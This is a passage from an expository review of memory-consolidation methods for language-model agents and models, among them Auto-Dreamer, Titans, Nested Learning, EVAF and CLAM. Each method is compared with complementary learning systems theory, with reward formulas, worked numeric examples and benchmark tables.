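*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to maintain an agent's memory. After each session, in which the agent attempts one task, the first model writes short notes, such as where an object usually is or how to cool something. Each note links to the full record of its session. The first model works quickly because it never reads older notes, but duplicates and contradictions build up. Every eight or ten sessions, a second model, the consolidator, reads the notes added since its last run and any older ones the agent retrieved in that time. It can also search the store and open the session records. It then writes a new set of notes to replace the ones it was given.

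The consolidator must rewrite a fact to keep it, whereas many memory systems keep a note until something deletes it. In one task, the agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. One of the writer's notes listed the crocodile as the longest-lived, another listed the sea turtle, and a third contained a garbled instruction about elephants. The agent followed the third note and repeated an impossible action 16 times. With the consolidator's notes, which contained an instruction to compare the lifespans of the animals listed, the agent finished in three steps.

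Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator by trial and error. A program gave a set of notes, $S$, to the agent and measured its average success on test tasks, $U(S)$. It then hid some of the notes at random and measured again. The reward was

$$r = U(S) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,U(S) - \bar{U}(S_{\text{hidden}})\,\bigr]$$

If the agent succeeds on 60 percent of the tasks with all the notes and on an average of 40 percent with some of them hidden, the bonus for the notes is 20 percentage points, scaled by $\alpha$. If every note had a duplicate, hiding some would barely lower the success rate, and the bonus would be close to zero.

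All training took place on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The tests also used ALFWorld, a household simulation, and WebArena, in which an agent navigates websites. The table gives success rates in percent, with the size of the store in tokens in brackets.

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| Best competing system | 34.1 (80,918) | 58.4 (62,947) | 52.0 (890) |
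| Auto-Dreamer, untrained consolidator | 31.4 (5,700) | 59.2 (6,900) | 46.6 (1,067) |
| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1 (6,947) | 60.2 (10,954) | 52.3 (927) |

Auto-Dreamer had a large lead in success rate only on ScienceWorld, the environment it was trained on. On ALFWorld it did about as well as the best rival while using a sixth of the memory, and on WebArena it had no real advantage. Most of the compression came from the rule that deletes old notes, since even the untrained version shrank the memory store to between a sixth and an eleventh of what the writer alone produced.

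Training also made the consolidator's notes too general. In the group of ALFWorld tasks that require examining an object under a lamp, the trained version did worse than the untrained one. In one case, its notes described how to examine an object but gave no locations, and the agent kept going back to the wrong desk. In the theory, the hippocampus still holds such details while the neocortex learns the gist. Auto-Dreamer's session records also keep these details, but the agent cannot search the records during a task.

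Like the theory's slow learner, the consolidator gathers structure from many episodes. Its notes most often drew on five earlier notes. On ScienceWorld it did worse when it ran after every session, probably because one session shows too little of what recurs. But consolidation leaves out older notes that the agent has not used recently, and the agent's weights stay the same. Ye and colleagues say they adopt the theory "not as a biological claim about language models" but as a way to organise the system.

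### Moving content between internal memories

*Consolidator* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) describes a model of about 30 million weights with two memories that store numbers instead of text. As the model reads, it writes into slots of its short-term memory. At the end of a segment, a network of about 12,350 weights transforms the contents of each slot in use and adds the result to the matching slot of the long-term memory. The system then clears the short-term memory and the cache of recent tokens.

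The test resembled the AB-AC experiment that McCloskey and Cohen's network failed. The model saw a label with eight examples of a rule, such as adding a fixed number to a digit and keeping the last digit of the sum. In a second segment, the same label came with a different fixed number. After the second clearing, the model applied the new rule correctly to an unseen digit 87.0 percent of the time. When Goo and colleagues replaced the learned transformation with plain copying in the same model, accuracy was 18.3 percent. With a memory from another episode, the model did no better than guessing.

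Plain copying got 86.9 percent right on the first rule but failed on the second because the system adds new content to old. These memories store angles, so if one rule were stored as 30 degrees and the next as 50, the slot would hold 80, which represents neither rule. The long-term memory also influences which slots the model uses for later text, and without that influence the score fell from 87.0 to 44.4 percent.

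These results come from a model whose other weights were frozen. When Goo and colleagues trained the whole model, plain copying reached 91.3 percent and the learned transformation 93.7 percent, a difference too small to show which method is better. The test was also very small, with two short segments, one label in use at a time and only arithmetic on digits.

Unlike the AB-AC volunteers, the model was supposed to discard its first list. The experiment therefore tests whether a store can be corrected, but not whether it can learn something new without losing the old. The content moves from one store to the other in one step, and the model never sees old material again, so there is no slow learner. Goo and colleagues call their terminology an engineering analogy.

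### Gradient updates while the model reads

Other designs change actual weights. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a transformer a second memory in the form of a small network that goes on training while the model reads. For each token, the system computes a key and a value, as attention does, and the small network $M$ has to produce the value $v_t$ when given the key $k_t$. Its error is

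$$\ell = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

A large gradient means that the network predicted badly, and the paper uses it as a measure of surprise. The update is

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the current token changes the memory, $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous change carries over, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory fades. The system computes all three from the current token.

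For example, let $M$ be a single number that starts at 0, and let a token have key 1 and value 2. The gradient is −4. With $\theta = 0.25$ and no fading, $M$ rises to 1. If the same pair comes again, the gradient is −2. Without carry-over, $M$ would reach 1.5. With $\eta = 0.5$, it reaches 2, the correct value. The carry-over is there because the gradient can shrink to almost nothing after a few surprising tokens, before the important part of a passage has ended.

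In tests on models of up to 760 million weights, Titans did better than transformers with the same context window and about as well as transformers that could read the whole text. It could also find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. However, *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices vague, which made its results hard to reproduce.

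This memory avoids forgetting only when $\alpha_t$ is small, and a large $\alpha_t$ clears space by design. Titans learns by gradient updates, but it reads a text in order without returning to earlier passages, and the rest of the network stays fixed. By the theory's criteria, it is therefore a fast store, even though it keeps its memories in weights.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents a follow-up design with more than two update speeds. The paper likens current language models to patients such as HM. Its new model, Hope, replaces each of the transformer's feed-forward networks with a chain of networks that update at different intervals. If one network updates every 10 steps and another every 1,000, the first updates 100 times for each update of the second.

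When the slow block updates, it uses the errors from all 1,000 steps together. This averages out some of the noise, which is the statistical argument for a slow learner, and mixes the material from those steps, but nothing older. The paper covers only consolidation that happens during use, not the kind that relies on replay. According to its successor, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), the chain only postpones forgetting, because knowledge can still disappear at a step when all the blocks update together.

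That successor adds an offline phase. Before updating a fast block, the system computes the block's new weights without applying them. It then adds a small set of weights to the next slower block and trains only those, until the model with the updated fast block gives the same answers as before. Finally, it applies the update and clears the extra weights that the fast block had collected in earlier rounds. The slower block grows with each round, although in practice the developers reserve the space at the start and unlock it gradually.

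During this phase the model receives no outside data, so it trains on text it generates itself, much like Robins's network with its pseudopatterns. Of all the systems here, this one and EVAF, described below, come closest to interleaving. A second stage, called dreaming, also has the model write practice material, and adds a randomly chosen group of weights during the writing to mix in unrelated knowledge. It then rewards the model for material that improves a copy of itself.

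Behrouz and colleagues tested the first stage on Llama models that had to sort texts into categories while new categories kept arriving. With the offline phase, Hope did better than without it, and better than a standard method that penalises changes to important weights. More rounds of consolidation also improved answers about long texts. Freezing old weights and adding new ones protects old knowledge, but in the theory the neocortex has the harder job of fitting new material into connections it already uses.

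### Choosing where to write

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5, with seven billion weights, to choose which of its own layers to change, without enlarging the model. The model reads a passage and lists up to 10 of its 28 layers. The system then trains an adapter on those layers and merges it into the model. An adapter is a small set of added weights that represents a change to a much larger grid of weights. A 2,000-by-8,000 grid has 16 million numbers, but multiplying a 2,000-by-8 grid by an 8-by-8,000 grid produces a grid of the same size from only 80,000 numbers.

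To teach the model to choose well, Wang and colleagues had it propose ten lists for each passage, tried them all, and kept the one with the highest reward:

$$r = \text{accuracy on the new passage} - \lambda \times \text{average drop on earlier passages}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a list that gives 40 percent on the new passage but lowers results on earlier ones by 10 points scores 30. A list that gives 36 percent and lowers earlier results by 2 points scores 34. The update from the highest-scoring list becomes part of the model, which then chooses layers for the next passage. The model never trains on the earlier passages again and is tested on them only to measure forgetting.

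After training, the model processed 100 new passages, one after another. The main comparison was with SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data.

| Method | Accuracy right after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, questions only | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
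| Learned choice, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Learned choice with the penalty | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The penalty clearly reduced forgetting, and SEAL's collapse is another example of catastrophic interference. But the original model, which had never seen the passages, answered 28.2 percent of the questions from general knowledge. After 100 updates, the best version answered 20.5 percent of the earlier questions, so it would have done better on them without any updates. Most of what it retained came from a choice that needs no learning, since always changing the last ten layers kept almost as much.

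For longer texts, the model read segments of 2,048 tokens and then answered questions from its weights alone. The method scored 42.3 percent on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and 37.0 percent on texts up to twice as long. Updating without choosing layers scored 36.5 and 23.0 percent. Training on the whole text at once, which mixes all its parts as interleaving does, scored 39.5 and 41.5 percent. The two length groups held only 40 and 20 texts, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

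### Choosing what to write

EVAF, by Han, chooses which experiences to write into an adapter. It scores each sentence in a stream for emotional charge, $V$, using an outside program, and for surprise, $S$, using the model's own prediction error. The gate is

$$P = \sigma\bigl(k_v(V-\tau_v)\bigr)\cdot\sigma\bigl(k_s(S-\tau_s)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. EVAF accepts a sentence if $P$ is above 0.55. If both factors are 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the sentence gets in. If one is 0.95 and the other 0.5, the product is 0.475 and it doesn't. Once four sentences have got in, the system trains the adapter for five steps on those four together with four earlier sentences drawn at random. A penalty, the anchor, keeps the adapter's weights from drifting far from where they started. In a stream of 210 sentences, this happened between three and eight times.

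Han removed the protections one at a time and measured the model's error on 30 sentences it had not trained on. This is the most direct test of interleaving in any of these papers. The results come from one run with GPT-2 (124 million weights).

| Version | Change in error on unseen sentences |
|---|---|
| Complete | −16% |
| Without the anchor | +7% |
| With random tokens in place of earlier sentences | +24% |
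| Without replay of earlier sentences | +34% |

Replay mattered most, as the 1995 theory predicts. But on TinyLlama, which is about nine times as large, even the complete version increased the error on unseen sentences by 8 percent, and removing parts of it made little difference.

EVAF's gate is harder to reconcile with the theory. Emotional charge is a reasonable criterion, since Kumaran and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus replays important events more often. Surprise is riskier because, in the vermilion experiments by Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, the least expected words did the most damage to unrelated knowledge. Sun, Advani and colleagues also argued that unpredictable details should stay in the hippocampus. Like Titans, EVAF sends the least expected material to the weights, and it has to rely on replay and the anchor to limit the damage.

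Another of Han's experiments tested what GPT-2 retained from a stream of 30 facts about five invented people, mixed with general statements. Its average error on the facts was 8.21 without learning, 5.75 with EVAF, and 2.18 when a search program put the relevant fact into its context. Han then gave the model a person's name and let it write freely. After EVAF, an average of 54 percent of the texts mentioned something typical of these people, such as climbing, compared with 1 percent before. The result varied greatly between runs, and updating the adapter on every sentence gave a higher average, 81 percent.

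Neither way of training the adapter got the model to produce details specific to one person, such as Reykjavik or the cello. Of the methods tried, only retrieval did. This is roughly what McClelland and colleagues expected of a system that learns slowly from a record that fades. Han describes EVAF as inspired by the theory but "not a cognitive model".

### CLAM: an adapter in a single pass

Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, wanted to change the weights without gradient updates during use. They say existing memory systems have "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex", and that training on each conversation is slow and works poorly for long histories. In their system, CLAM, a hypernetwork (a network that produces another network's weights) reads the conversations and outputs a finished adapter for the language model.

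CLAM passes each session through the frozen language model and collects the activity at every layer. The hypernetwork condenses this activity into a state with a fixed number of slots. It reads the new session in the light of the state left by earlier ones, lets the slots exchange information, and arrives at a new reading $x$ for each slot. A gate $g$ between 0 and 1 then determines how far the slot $Q$ moves towards the reading:

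$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-g)\,Q_{\text{old}} + g\,x$$

The full version also rescales the result to keep the numbers from drifting. Suppose a slot holds 10 and the new reading is 2. With a gate of 0.1 the slot moves to 9.2, while with a gate of 0.9 it moves to 2.8. This is the running average from the argument for a slow learner, with $g$ in place of the learning rate. But the gate varies across slots and sessions, so some slots can keep stable facts while others store new ones.

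After the last session, the hypernetwork turns the state into an adapter for every layer, between 2.4 and 4.7 million numbers depending on the language model. The adapter is the same size after two sessions or fifty. Because the adapter cannot hold every date and name exactly, CLAM also stores the sessions as separate records, in pieces of at most 1,800 characters. For each question, it adds the five most similar pieces to the context, and the model answers using both the adapter and these pieces.

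### How CLAM learned to write adapters

A larger language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, read a complete history and answered a question about it. The training program adjusted the hypernetwork until the small model could give the same answer using only the adapter. This training did not use the record store, so the adapter had to hold the answer.

Public collections were far too small for such training, so Suri and Manocha used Llama to invent about 24,000 people, each with a chain of about two dozen events, and to write conversations in which these people mention the events. Some events contradict earlier ones, so the system has to learn to prefer the latest version. This produced about 900,000 training examples. The program removed any question that the small model could answer without the history, roughly one in five.

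### What CLAM scored

The tests were LoCoMo and the shorter version of LongMemEval, and a language model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers judged correct for three small language models.

| System | LoCoMo: Gemma 2 (2B) | LoCoMo: Qwen3 (4B) | LoCoMo: Mistral (7B) | LongMemEval: Gemma 2 | LongMemEval: Qwen3 | LongMemEval: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.3 | 39.3 | 43.4 | 53.2 |
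| Record store alone | 40.6 | 40.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 | 41.6 | 46.8 |
| Adapter alone | 21.9 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| Mem0 | 41.8 | 50.4 | 43.2 | 25.6 | 49.7 | 32.9 |

The abstract claims that CLAM outperforms every system that stores text by 1 to 45 points. With Qwen3 on LongMemEval, however, Mem0 scored 49.7 percent and CLAM 43.4. The 95 percent interval for that gap runs from 16.2 points in Mem0's favour to 3.5 in CLAM's, so the test doesn't show which is better. CLAM's 1.2-point lead over Mem0 on LoCoMo with the same model is just as uncertain. CLAM's clearest advantage over Mem0 is speed. With Qwen3, it took about 10 seconds to build its memory of a LoCoMo conversation, while Mem0 took about 200 seconds and made 49 calls to a language model.

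On LoCoMo, adding the adapter to the record store raised the score by 7 to 11 points. On LongMemEval the gain was 2 to 6 points, and with Gemma and Qwen3 the interval included zero. The adapter seems to help with questions that combine several sessions. Of the 27 such questions in LongMemEval, the record store alone answered one to three correctly, depending on the language model, and the full system answered seven to nine. On the 29 questions about facts that had changed, the adapter slightly lowered the scores of two of the three models. With Gemma, for instance, correct answers fell from 18 to 15.

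To test whether the adapter only makes up for poor search, Suri and Manocha gave the models exactly the right records on LoCoMo. The adapter still added about 5 points with Gemma and Qwen3, but nothing with Mistral. It added most, 12 to 15 points, on the questions where ordinary search had missed the evidence. But when they replaced the language-model judge with a check that the answer contained the expected words, the adapter's gain on LoCoMo shrank to between 0.5 and 3 points. Like EVAF's, the adapter seems to supply the gist of an answer more often than its exact content.

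Both tests also left out the questions that the conversations don't answer. Those would have been hard for CLAM, because when Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on a book, it invented an answer to every unanswerable question.

### Whether CLAM consolidates

CLAM's adapter learns as fast as its record store, because the hypernetwork processes each session in one pass and never returns to it, although Suri and Manocha present the adapter as the slow learner and the record store as the fast one. Nothing replays old sessions, so they survive in the adapter only as far as the gates preserve them. The slow, interleaved learning took place earlier, when the hypernetwork trained on 900,000 examples from thousands of invented people. It learned how to write memories, much as Larimar's encoder and decoder did. The language model's own weights never change, and each user's adapter can be removed.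 In the theory's terms, CLAM combines two fast stores, one of separate records and one distributed.

Some evidence suggests that a compressed store of this kind works better for long histories than repeated gradient updates do. Suri and Manocha trained all the weights of each model on a conversation, and the models scored 33 to 39 percent on a sample of LoCoMo questions without any records, compared with 18 to 22 percent for CLAM's adapter alone. On LongMemEval, whose histories are about four and a half times as long, full training scored 5 to 8 percent and the adapter 15 to 16 percent.

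The evidence that the state accumulates knowledge across sessions is weaker. When Suri and Manocha discarded the system's state at every session, the adapter's score on LoCoMo fell by about 5 points with Gemma and Qwen3, but rose from 23.8 to 24.1 percent with Mistral. Replacing the learned gate with one that always overwrites the slot lowered the score by at most 1.3 points with any of the three models.
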